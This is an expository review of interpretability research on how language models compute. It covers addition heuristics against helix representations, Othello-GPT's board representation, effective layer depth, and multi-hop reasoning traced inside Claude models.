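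Their ablations support the classification. Switching off all the neurons for one addition rule reduced average accuracy to 56% on sums that fit the rule and to 86% on sums that didn't. Accuracy on matching sums didn't fall to zero, partly because several other rules apply to each sum.

The sums that Llama 3 8B got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, but these neurons contributed slightly less to the right answer's score. The errors therefore do not seem to come from too few rules applying.

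The rules also don't seem to be left over from an early stage of training. They accumulated gradually in saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from 23,000 to 143,000 training steps, and at every stage switching off 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. By contrast, the small networks that grokked modular addition replaced their memorised answers with a compact method.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that language models do arithmetic using a "bag of heuristics", rather than by memorising sums or using a robust algorithm. The models they studied store several digits in one token, and they caution that a model with a token for each digit might work differently.

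### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found what looks much more like an algorithm in almost the same models. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and the models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right, respectively.

In all three models, the activity for a number $a$ is close to a weighted combination of nine quantities:

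$$a, \quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T} \ \text{ and } \ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \quad \text{for } T = 2,\ 5,\ 10 \text{ and } 100$$

The cosine and sine with $T = 10$ place the number on a circle that repeats every ten steps, so 7, 17 and 27 are at the same point and the circle gives the last digit. The circle with $T = 2$ separates odd from even, and the one with $T = 100$ gives the approximate size. The linear term $a$ stretches each circle into a spiral, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the arrangement a helix.

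Researchers tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by running it on a sum with the wrong first number and then inserting activity for the right one. The real activity raised the right answer's score by 8.34. Activity rebuilt from the helix's nine quantities raised it by 7.21, while activity rebuilt from nine ordinary powers of $a$ raised it by only 3.09. Removing the helix from the activity damaged addition about as much as removing all the activity for that number.

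GPT-J seems to add in three stages. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices for the two numbers to the last position. Feed-forward blocks 14 to 18 build a helix for the total, and blocks 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark say this is the same method of adding angles that small networks learn for modular addition.

The evidence is weakest for the middle stage, because the researchers couldn't isolate how the blocks turn two helices into a third, although they suspect trigonometric identities. The helix for the total also mattered less in Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the three models, and the models may combine this method with others. On three of five other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, the helix explained less than a standard statistical summary of the same size.

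### Two routes to 95

Anthropic's circuit tracing found a mixture of the two descriptions. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one route estimates the total. Features for "about 36" and "about 60" lead to a feature for a total near 92. A separate route works out the last digit. One feature is active when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9, and it leads to a feature for totals ending in 5. Together the two routes give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

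The model never has to carry a 1 from one column to the next, because any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. The rough route only has to be right to within about five either way. (When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method, including the carried 1.)

The feature for 6 plus 9 is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In one citation, the model has to predict the year of volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960, and it can get the answer, 1995, by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the 6 plus 9 feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The model therefore uses the same feature in different kinds of text rather than learning a separate rule for each, even though the feature covers only one entry in the addition table.

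The method generalises less well to larger numbers. For a six-digit total near 950,000, a rough route with the same proportional accuracy would leave nearly 10,000 candidates with the right last digit, so the model would need further routes for the digits in between. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) contrasts Claude's method with the cleaner algorithms that small models trained only on arithmetic learn for numbers of several digits.

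### One mechanism at two levels

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes two camps, one attributing arithmetic in language models to algorithms and the other to heuristics. But a neuron that takes its input from a helix can follow the kind of rule Nikankin and colleagues describe. For example, a neuron could respond most strongly to totals ending in 8 by adding three waves, with periods 2, 5 and 10, that all peak at those totals.

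| Last digit of the total | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 7 or 9 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| 6 or 0 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| 5 or 1 | −1 | −0.81 | −0.31 | −2.12 |
| 4 or 2 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 0.50 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

With an offset of −1, this neuron is active only for totals that end in 8. A neuron that uses the wave with period 100 is active over a broad range of totals. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that about 1% of GPT-J's neurons were enough to complete 80% of the prompts. When they replaced these neurons' inputs with sums of such waves, the model performed about three quarters as well as it did with the real inputs.

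Anthropic's *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer example of one computation that fits both descriptions. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line of text. The model represents the number of characters already in the line as a position on a curve, and families of features each cover a stretch of that curve. The computation can be described as many separate detectors or as operations on the curve.

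Some small networks learn modular addition by a method known as the "clock", and others by a variant called the "pizza". According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), both approximate the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after division by several others. Claude uses a related principle when it combines a last digit with a rough size.

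The two descriptions are still not equivalent. Some of the important features in Claude, such as one for numbers that begin with 95, don't correspond to waves. A model may also have periodic structure that is of little use. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found periodic structure in every kind of language model tested, but a linear probe could use it to separate numbers by their remainders only with some combinations of data, architecture and training.

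Ablating the helix harms addition in general, as one would expect of a compact procedure, while ablating one group of neurons mostly harms the sums that fit that group's rule. This suggests that the models have a general way of representing numbers, which many partly reliable neurons then use to find the answer. We can't tell whether a single procedure coordinates those neurons until somebody isolates the step that builds the helix for the total.

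### A board that nobody described

The same disagreement arose over Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Every move must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can flip discs on the far side of the board, so the position is hard to track from a list of moves.

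In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a small eight-layer transformer, on 20 million games made of random legal moves. The model received only the names of the squares played, such as E3 or D3, and had to predict the next one. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

The researchers then trained a probe for each square to predict from the model's activity whether the square was black, white or empty. Li reports in The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* that these probes were wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with 26.2% on an untrained copy of the model. The researchers also altered the activity until the probes' output matched a different board, and the model's predictions changed to fit the new board, differing from its correct set of legal moves by an average of 0.12 squares. This worked even for boards that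 no sequence of legal moves could produce, so the predictions can't simply have come from looking up a similar game.

The probes in this study were small neural networks, because linear probes failed on more than 20% of squares. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell was not impressed at first. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025), she explains that the Othello network's activity might contain only a compressed list of moves, from which a powerful probe could learn to work out the board.

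Neel Nanda largely removed this objection in 2023. He found that linear probes reached 99.5% accuracy when they looked for "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white, where "mine" means the colour of the player about to move. If a direction in the network's activity is positive for "mine", a black disc that stays where it is gives a positive value on Black's turn and a negative one on White's, so a linear probe for "black" gets contradictory signals. Nanda could also make the model treat a disc as the other player's by reversing its value in that direction. Mitchell and some collaborators tried to disprove these results and failed.

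In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven different language models on Othello and found that they learned very similar features of the board. This makes it unlikely that the original result was an accident of one network, but it doesn't explain how a network works out the state of the board.

### How the board gets there

Working under Nanda's supervision, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) took up that question in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*. They suspect that Othello-GPT uses many independent rules that each cover a small part of the board. One such rule is that if somebody has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. This is wrong if B4 or C4 was already the player's own disc. In such cases the model gets those squares right only in later layers.

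Lin and colleagues found further rules in the part of the network that chooses legal moves. A line of the opponent's discs with one's own disc at the end makes the square at the other end playable, and there are 1,036 such patterns on the board. Individual neurons in layers 4 to 6 detected about three quarters of them almost perfectly. Other neurons depended mainly on how many moves had been played, which is useful because corner squares are rarely playable early on. They acknowledge that they can't rule out a single compact algorithm alongside these rules.

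Several commenters on the post questioned whether a good algorithm would look any different. A short loop that checks for legal moves makes the computer perform a long series of local checks. A parallel machine would do them all at once, and an observer would see many apparently unrelated rules. One commenter suggested a criterion from circuit theory, where a family of circuits counts as an algorithm if one short program can generate the circuit for every input size. Othello-GPT's rules may likewise amount to an algorithm if a short description generates them all.

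The network's depth also limits what it could do. The obvious method, updating the board after each move, takes up to 60 dependent steps, but Othello-GPT has only eight layers. It can't start from the previous move's finished board, because that board is complete only around the middle layers, and by then the network's work on the current move has reached the same depth. Othello moves are also harder to combine in pairs than cup shuffles, because which discs a move flips depends on what is already on the board. Rules that are usually right, followed by corrections, may be close to the best that eight layers can do. If so, the rules reflect the limit on depth as well as any tendency of training to produce heuristics.

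Later work partly confirms the rule-based account. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) tried to describe each neuron with a decision tree, a series of up to four yes/no questions about the board. The trees described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 well. When the researchers replaced well-described neurons in several layers with their trees, the model still predicted legal moves accurately, but it did much worse when they removed those neurons.

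They also switched off the neurons that detect one particular line and looked at positions where that line made a move legal. For squares outside the centre, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of these positions, compared with 8% of positions where a different line made the same move legal. The neurons therefore do roughly what their rules describe, but in most positions something else kept the move's probability up. Singh and colleagues also mention that in 2025 Maar found circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next across the whole board and do not follow local rules. Two of Singh's co-authors had worked on the 2024 study, so the two results are not fully independent.

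The choice of training games mattered a great deal. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that Vafa and colleagues compared the original model, trained on random games, with one trained on real championship games. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, and a model that relies on the board should allow the same next moves after each of them. The original model generally passed this test. The championship model accepted a move after one opening and rejected it after another that led to the same position. When the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. Experts play a narrow range of openings, so a model can predict their moves well without learning to handle every board.

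Even the model trained on random games gets worse as a game goes on. Cao and colleagues found that the total probability it gives to illegal moves rises to 7.1% by move 58. (The 0.01% error rate counts only the model's top choice.) This could happen because the model uses a bag of heuristics, which have more chances to fail in a long game, or because it has too few layers for the additional dependent steps a long game requires.

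### What would count as a world model?

People who cite Othello-GPT often say it has a "world model", a term with no agreed definition. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Mitchell draws several criteria from the literature. A world model captures causes, not only statistical associations. It is abstract, or compressed, and the system can use it without too much work. It is also relevant to the system's tasks.

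Mitchell also borrows a scale from the computer scientist Jacob Andreas that ranks models of the solar system by the questions people can answer with them. A lookup table holds answers to a fixed list of questions. A map shows which planet is closest to the sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, shows where the planets will be next month. A simulator that includes gravity can also show what would happen if the sun were heavier.

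By these criteria, Mitchell accepts that Othello-GPT's board representation is causal and relevant, because changing it changes the predicted moves in the right way. She doesn't think anyone has shown that it is abstract or easy to use. If Lin and colleagues are right, the model works only for this version of the game and couldn't adapt to a ten-by-ten board. That test would be a little unfair, since Othello-GPT has no tokens for the additional squares and couldn't output a move there. Vafa's test is a better measure of abstraction because it checks whether the network treats different move sequences that lead to the same position as equivalent. The result depended on the training games.

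Mitchell suspects that people also use a mixture of abstract models and heuristics. She guesses that limited memory and energy force people to form abstractions, while a large network can store an enormous number of specific rules. The small networks that grokked under weight decay, which penalised memorisation, partly fit this guess.

### Is a bag of heuristics all there is?

In 2024 a contributor to online discussions of AI safety generalised these findings into a hypothesis, a forerunner of the lookup table of circuits. The hypothesis is that everything a neural network computes can usefully be described as a bag of heuristics, which are simple, local and understandable functions learned from the training data. Each layer contains many heuristics, and later layers use their outputs. On this view, networks generalise when they combine heuristics in ways that did not occur in training.

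The main objection is that no observation could prove the hypothesis wrong, because any computation, including long division and a search through possible chess moves, can be broken down into a large enough bag of simple functions. The hypothesis's proponent accepted this but replied that one part can still be tested, the claim that people will be able to understand the heuristics and how they produce an answer.

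A critic answered that this claim doesn't follow from the hypothesis, because every logic gate in a computer is easy to understand but a few billion of them together are not. The proponent thought a person would rarely need to follow that many heuristics at once, and that AI tools could help with the labelling. The proponent also conceded that the evidence is biased, because simple rules are much easier for researchers to find than complicated structures.

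Another exchange concerned codes that shift every letter by a fixed number of places. GPT-4 was unusually good at decoding shifts of 13, which are common online, as one would expect if it relied on rules for familiar cases. But it was also better at small shifts than at large ones, even though small shifts are less common, and a critic took this as a sign of real, if unreliable, step-by-step work. The proponent replied that a heuristic for moving one letter along, which the model could repeat only a few times, would have the same effect. Researchers could test this by looking inside the network for components that turn A into B and B into C. The reply also leaves much less to disagree about, because a simple rule that a network applies repeatedly is already a short algorithm.

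The critic who raised the comparison with logic gates proposed making the hypothesis precise by setting limits. For example, each heuristic might depend on fewer than five others and affect fewer than five, or the whole network might have fewer than 50 layers of heuristics. The proponent preferred to wait for more experiments. Singh and colleagues' decision trees come close to testing such a limit. Rules with at most four questions described 45% of the neurons in Othello-GPT's layer 5 well. The other 55% are evidence against any version of the hypothesis in which every neuron must follow such a short rule, but not against one that allows several short rules to share a neuron in superposition.

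## Do large language models make use of all their layers?

A model with 96 layers could apply a long chain of heuristics, each using the output of the one before, but training may produce a much shorter chain. A model's effective depth is the number of layers that compute something new for later layers to use, rather than refining an answer already formed. No single test measures effective depth directly, so researchers combine several.

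### How to measure effective depth

Layer $l$ of a transformer adds a vector $\Delta_l$ to the residual stream $h_l$. The ratio $\|\Delta_l\| / \|h_l\|$ measures how much the layer changes the stream. The direction of $\Delta_l$ relative to $h_l$ roughly indicates the kind of change, though superposition makes it a less reliable guide. A vector at right angles to the stream probably adds something new, one that points the same way strengthens what is already there, and one that points the opposite way erases some of it.

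Researchers also skip layers. They run a prompt normally, run it again without layer $s$, and compare what a later layer $l$ adds in the two runs:

$$\frac{\|\Delta_l - \bar{\Delta}_l\|}{\|\Delta_l\|}$$

Here $\bar{\Delta}_l$ is what layer $l$ adds when layer $s$ is missing. A value near 0 means that layer $l$ does not depend on layer $s$. Layer $s$ can still be important for the model's final prediction even if no later layer depends on it.

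The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, produces an early prediction by applying the network's final scoring step to the residual stream after an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between. The tuned lens does the same but first corrects the stream with a small trained map for each layer. If the early prediction already matches the final one, the remaining layers have at most refined it.

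### A change halfway through the network

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) applied these tests to Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, mostly using ten grade-school maths problems. Layers in the first half contribute fairly steadily to the stream. Near the middle of the network, the contributions drop sharply, especially from attention, and they grow again only in the last few layers. Much of the first half tends to erase what is in the stream, while the second half strengthens it. The logit lens prediction also starts to approach the final one at about the middle.

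Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on what later layers added, but it affected the model's prediction about as much as skipping an early layer. These late layers therefore do important work, but mostly independently of each other. In another test, the researchers skipped layers only at earlier positions in the text and measured the effect at later positions. Skipping layers in the second half had almost no effect there, apart from a few layers at the very top, so the second half does not seem to compute intermediate results that later tokens use.

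Csordás and colleagues tested whether deeper models compute anything new by training linear maps to predict the activity in each layer of Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48 layers, from each layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28. If the larger model used its extra layers for new kinds of computation, those layers should be hard to predict. Instead, layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the middle layers of the smaller model best predicted the middle layers of the larger one. The researchers conclude that the larger model spreads the same computation over more layers. However, the prediction error is averaged over the whole activity vector, so the test could miss a small but important new computation. Among 132 open models, the deeper ones generally performed better, even after the researchers controlled for other aspects of scale.

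Other groups removed layers. Gromov and colleagues deleted half the layers of a language model with little effect on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, but the model got worse at maths. Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, removed one layer at a time from Qwen3, LLaMA2 and DeepSeek models and found that many layers beyond the 18th made little difference to MMLU scores. A layer that contributes little to a knowledge test may still be necessary for arithmetic.

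### What small contributions do and do not show

Geometry explains some of the decline in later layers. Suppose every layer adds a vector of length 1, at right angles to everything before it. After four layers the total has length 2, so the fifth changes it by 50%. After 40 layers the total has length $\sqrt{40} \approx 6.3$, and the next layer changes it by only 16% and turns it by about nine degrees, even though what it adds is completely new.

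Sun and colleagues treat layers as similar if the angle between their states is small. In Qwen3-8B, the states of nearly half the layers are within 36 degrees of the previous layer's state. But in the example with perpendicular vectors, this would also be true of every layer from the third onwards.

Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, make this argument precise. They compute an index that equals the number of layers $L$ if the states after different layers are unrelated, and 1 if they are all the same. For perpendicular contributions of equal size, the index is

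$$\frac{2L}{L+1}$$

which is always below 2. Models with at least seven billion parameters and 32 to 64 layers score between 1.15 and 2.30. It would be easy to conclude that they use only about two layers, but a model whose layers all did something different would score about the same. Fifteen of the 16 models tested did fall below the formula's value, typically by 20 to 44%, mainly because their layers add overlapping vectors. Gahtan and colleagues don't regard this as evidence that the layers are unused.

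This geometry can't explain why the relative contribution of each layer drops sharply in the middle of Llama 3.1 70B, because in the example it declines gradually, from 16% after 40 layers to 11% after 79. The geometry also can't explain why skipping late layers has so little effect on other layers.

But even if the second half of the network only refines an answer, the first half could still perform many sequential steps. In Llama 3.1 70B the first half has 40 layers, and the skipping tests suggest that these layers depend on each other. Forty layers are enough to track about a thousand cup shuffles by the pairwise method. An effective depth of 40 could therefore reflect either a fairly long computation or a single layer of heuristics that many layers repeat. To distinguish the two, one has to check whether the early layers take more steps when a problem requires more.

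### Do harder problems use more layers?

Csordás and colleagues summarised where a model does its work with a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect $e_l$ on later tokens:

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\, e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

For example, a four-layer network with effects of 4, 3, 2 and 1 has a score of 2, and one with effects of 1, 2, 3 and 4 has a score of 3. If harder problems needed more layers, the score would rise with difficulty. The researchers found no rise across the five difficulty levels of MATH, a set of competition problems, or with the number of steps in MQuAKE, a set of questions that require several facts in a row. They used only 20 examples per level.

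Another experiment replaced the activity at one position and layer with an uninformative average, to see how far into the network the model still needed the original. In a simple arithmetic question for Llama 3.1 8B, all the tokens mattered until about the middle of the network, and hardly any mattered after that. Tokens used in later parts of the calculation didn't matter for more layers than those used in earlier parts. This is evidence against the model working through the calculation in order, but not against it solving the calculation in parallel, which may not need extra depth.

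*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) extended these tests to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. One measure is the point where layers switch from erasing to strengthening the stream. The table gives this point for the versions trained to follow instructions, as a fraction of each model's layers.

| Model | Everyday language | Grade-school maths | Contest maths |
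|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 7B | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| 14B | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| 32B | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

Larger models have more effective layers, but the fraction of layers that are effective stays about the same. All four models switch somewhat later on grade-school maths than on everyday language, but contest maths, which is much harder, doesn't delay the switch any further. Versions trained to write long chains of reasoning show no consistent increase in effective layers either. Hu and colleagues suggest that such training improves results because the models reason over longer texts, not because they compute more for each token.

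The researchers acknowledge that their measures are unstable. For one of the 1.5B reasoning models, a measure based on the logit lens gave an effective depth of 7% of the layers for grade-school maths and 89% for contest maths. Averaging over a whole written solution is also a problem, because a harder problem's solution may just have more steps, without any single token being harder to predict.

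In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) designed a test that avoids this. The model reads a short story about a family, such as one in which Ana has a son, Ben, and Ben has a sister, Carla. It then completes "Therefore, Carla is Ana's" with a single token. The researchers vary the number of relationships in the chain from two to ten, and the model has to combine them all in one forward pass.

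In most of the smaller pretrained models, the right answer started to appear at the same layer however long the chain was. In several larger ones, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, it started to appear several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Information about a relationship also tended to start moving to other words at an earlier layer in longer stories. Curth and colleagues describe this as limited evidence that models adapt their use of depth to the problem.

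The evidence became much clearer when the researchers trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task. When they used LoRA to adjust only the attention weights, the answer appeared at similar depths for all chain lengths, although the models spread the exchange of information between words over more layers for longer chains. When they trained every weight instead, accuracy on longer chains also rose later in the network, especially in larger models. These models used many more of their layers to move information between words.

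The fully retrained models, in which every weight could change, lost their general language ability and did worse on chains of 11 to 15 relationships, longer than any in training. The LoRA models kept their language ability and remained accurate on the longer chains. Curth and colleagues suggest that a model which already uses its full depth for the training problems has no layers left for longer ones. The comparison is imperfect because all the stories fit into three generations and the longest ones may allow shortcuts. Still, the results show that a standard transformer can learn to use more layers for harder problems, and that the need to handle ordinary language may make this less likely.

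### Some words settle earlier than others

The number of layers a model uses also varies from word to word. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) applied the tuned lens to four models, including Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B. In Pythia-6.9B, the top prediction was one of the ten most common tokens in more than three quarters of cases after the first layer, compared with about a third after the last. Later layers overturned around 80% of these early predictions. When the final prediction was a word like "the", it first ranked top at about layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives first ranked top closer to layer 20.

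Answers with several tokens showed a similar pattern. For facts with three-token answers, such as "New York City", the first token became the model's top prediction at around layer 27 in Pythia-6.9B, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12. Once "New" and "York" are in the text, "City" is easy to predict.

These differences don't necessarily mean that the model performs more dependent steps for harder words. If the model predicts common words by default before it has used much context, they will appear early whenever they are right. Gupta and colleagues have stronger evidence for two stages in multiple-choice questions. They copied activity from a question about whether a review was positive or negative into a question with the options A to D. The model still answered with one of the four letters when they copied an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they copied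 a layer after a certain point. The model thus settles on a set of possible answers first and chooses among them later, so the late layers help determine the answer to these questions.

*Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measures the share of tokens whose prediction settles only in roughly the last 15% of layers. Across eight versions of reasoning models and four hard maths and science tests, responses with a larger share of these tokens tended to be more accurate, with an average correlation of 0.69. The correlation between response length and accuracy was −0.59. Each correlation was calculated from only five groups of responses, and the correlation between the share and accuracy was negative in two of the 32 combinations of model and test, so the average is more informative than any single result. These correlations don't show that late changes in the prediction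 cause the right answers.

### Why later layers do less

One explanation is normalisation. Most current language models rescale the residual stream to a standard size before passing it to each block, but add the block's output to the unscaled stream. This design, called Pre-LN, makes training stable, but the stream grows with every layer. If the blocks' outputs don't grow as fast, later blocks change its direction less and less. Sun and colleagues trained two small models that differed only in where they applied normalisation. In the Pre-LN model, removing almost any single layer after the first did little damage. In the other, which rescales the stream after adding each block's output, the later layers mattered more than the early ones.

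Their remedy is to divide the rescaled input of layer $l$ by $\sqrt{l}$, which slows the growth of the stream. It lowered the loss in models of up to seven billion parameters. However, *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2025) found that a 1.7-billion-parameter model with this remedy reached its best accuracy at an even earlier layer than an ordinary model did. The remedy may therefore help for reasons other than deeper computation.

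Kapl and colleagues had more success with a different training schedule. They started with a shallow model and repeatedly inserted copies of its middle layers during training. On a simple reasoning task, an ordinary model came close to its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models' accuracy kept rising up to the last layer. The better of the two growth methods raised accuracy on maths word problems from 13.75% to 18.59%, with the same loss on ordinary text. The grown and ordinary models had the same final architecture and data, so how much depth a model uses also depends on the path that training takes, as with the cup-shuffling models.

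Ordinary models use a smaller share of their layers as they get deeper. In *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026) trained models with 12 to 32 layers and counted a layer as effective if replacing it with the best linear map raised the loss by more than 10%. All 12 layers of the shallowest model were effective, but only 18 of the 32 in the deepest were. Models used more of their layers if they were trained with stronger weight decay or longer texts, or if only some of their weights were active for each token. Csordás and colleagues had suspected that weight decay would have the opposite effect, because it discourages late layers from compensating for the larger residual stream with larger weights.

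Newer designs suggest that the limit is not inherent in stacking layers. *LayerRoPE* (2026) reports that ordinary Pre-LN models stopped improving beyond 256 layers and got worse at 512, while a modified design kept improving up to 512. *DepthBench* (2026) compares several ways of connecting layers and finds that the late layers stay distinct in some but become increasingly alike in others.

Another explanation is that many layers do the same job and average out each other's errors, much as Veit and colleagues proposed for image networks. If each of $L$ layers makes an independent error of size $1/L$, the total error is about $1/\sqrt{L}$. Near its minimum the loss grows with the square of the error, so the part that depends on depth should fall as $1/L$. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, fitted data from about 200 language models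 and found that this part falls as $L^{-1.2 \pm 0.3}$. They can't exclude other mechanisms that would give the same result. They also point out that layers may form groups that do different jobs, with averaging inside each group. To complete "The Space Needle is in downtown", for example, Pythia-12B uses an earlier group of layers to retrieve information about the Space Needle and a later one to extract "Seattle". A model can therefore average over most of its layers and still compute in sequence.

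Training on ordinary text may also do little to make a model use its depth. Most words don't require a long calculation, and many can't be predicted exactly, so the model lowers its loss by adjusting the probabilities of plausible alternatives. Csordás and colleagues tested this by training small transformers from scratch on maths problems. The small models used more layers for later steps of a calculation, but a pretrained Llama model mostly didn't, even after further training on maths. The small models also used more of their layers for the answer when they weren't also trained to predict the question, though a model that reuses its layers in a loop used more of its depth even when it was. The researchers examined only four problems in this way, but the result agrees with what Curth and colleagues found when they retrained every weight on a single task.

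### Networks with a thousand layers

Much greater depth clearly helped in one case from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by acting and observing the results. Networks in this field usually have only two to five layers, but Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, trained networks with up to 1,024 layers to control simulated robots. The robots had to reach given goals without demonstrations or a reward designed to guide them. One network, the actor, chose the movements, and another, the critic, learned which movements lead towards which goals.

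Adding layers improved performance more than widening them did. Going from four layers to as many as 64 improved performance two to five times on tasks with a robot arm, more than 20 times in some long mazes and more than 50 times on tasks with a humanoid body.

Performance often jumped at a particular depth, and the robots' behaviour changed with it. The humanoid fell or threw itself towards the goal with four layers, but walked upright with 16. In a maze with a wall in the way, the humanoid collapsed with 64 layers but learned to vault over the wall with 256. In another maze, a four-layer critic rated positions roughly by their straight-line distance from the goal, even when a wall was in between, while a 64-layer critic had learned the route around the wall.

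Such jumps are hard to explain if extra layers only average out errors, which should bring gradual improvement. But the score counts how long the robot stays near the goal, so a gradual improvement in balance could also produce a jump once the robot can reach it. Wang and colleagues didn't skip layers or trace what the layers compute. Greater depth may have helped without any long chain of dependent steps, by making the networks easier to train or able to represent more complicated functions.

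Deeper networks also gathered better data because they explored more. To separate the two effects, the researchers trained a deep and a shallow network on experience that a third network had collected. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the third network was deep, but both did badly when it was shallow and had explored little. With other common learning algorithms, performance stopped improving at four layers. Extra depth also didn't help much when the original method had to learn from a fixed set of recorded data.

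## Can a model take several dependent steps before it writes a word?

Skipping layers shows how much a model depends on its depth, but not what the layers compute in sequence. To find that out, researchers ask the model questions whose answers depend on an intermediate result that appears in neither the question nor the answer. They look for that result inside the network and check whether changing it changes the answer.

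### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would first recall that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. Researchers call each lookup a hop and the unstated intermediate result, here Texas, the bridge. But the model could get the right answer without the bridge if Dallas and Austin often appear together in its training text.

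Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used Anthropic's circuit tracing to see which route the model takes. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which then combine with features for naming a capital and push the output towards "Austin". A shortcut that bypasses Texas also contributes to the answer.

When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in the model itself, the Texas features weakened and the model named the capitals of other states. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from the same question asked about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still contained "Dallas", so a memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain the new answer.

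### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

The same study examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the first word of the second line, rather than only when it reached the rhyme.

These features also influenced the words before the rhyme. The model wrote that the man's hunger was "like a starving rabbit", and the "rabbit" features helped produce the word "like". When the researchers suppressed those features, the model chose words that led to "habit" instead. In 25 other poems, they inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended the line with the inserted word 70% of the time.

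Lindsey and colleagues found planned rhymes in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or their tools may have missed some plans. Circuit tracing gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successful cases, so the examples show that the model can work this way but not how often it does.

The limit on depth also applies when the model plans a rhyme. Attention lets later forward passes use the activity stored at the line break, but each layer can only use what lower layers computed at earlier positions. A chain therefore can't have more steps than the model has layers, however many positions it spans, unless the model reads back a word it has written.

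### Swapping the middle step in fifty questions

Anthropic tested hidden intermediate steps more systematically in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). For each word in the vocabulary, the researchers averaged across a thousand texts to find the direction in each layer that most raises the chance of the model saying that word now or later. They could then see which words a layer was representing and swap one for another.

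Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 represented "spider". When researchers replaced this representation with one of "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-hop questions, similar replacements produced the answer that fits the new intermediate concept in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

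Exchanging the bridge, "spider", took effect about 17% earlier in the network than exchanging the answer, "8". If the direction for "spider" simply contained a little of the answer, both exchanges should have worked in the same layers.

The steps of longer chains also appeared in order. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Opus 4.5 has to compute 21, then 42, then 49. The number 21 became the most prominent of all words about 71% of the way through the layers, 42 followed about 8% further on, and 49 came only in the last layers. Interventions confirmed that each number mattered at the depth where it became prominent. Csordás and colleagues had found no such order in the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, so larger or newer models may make better use of their depth.

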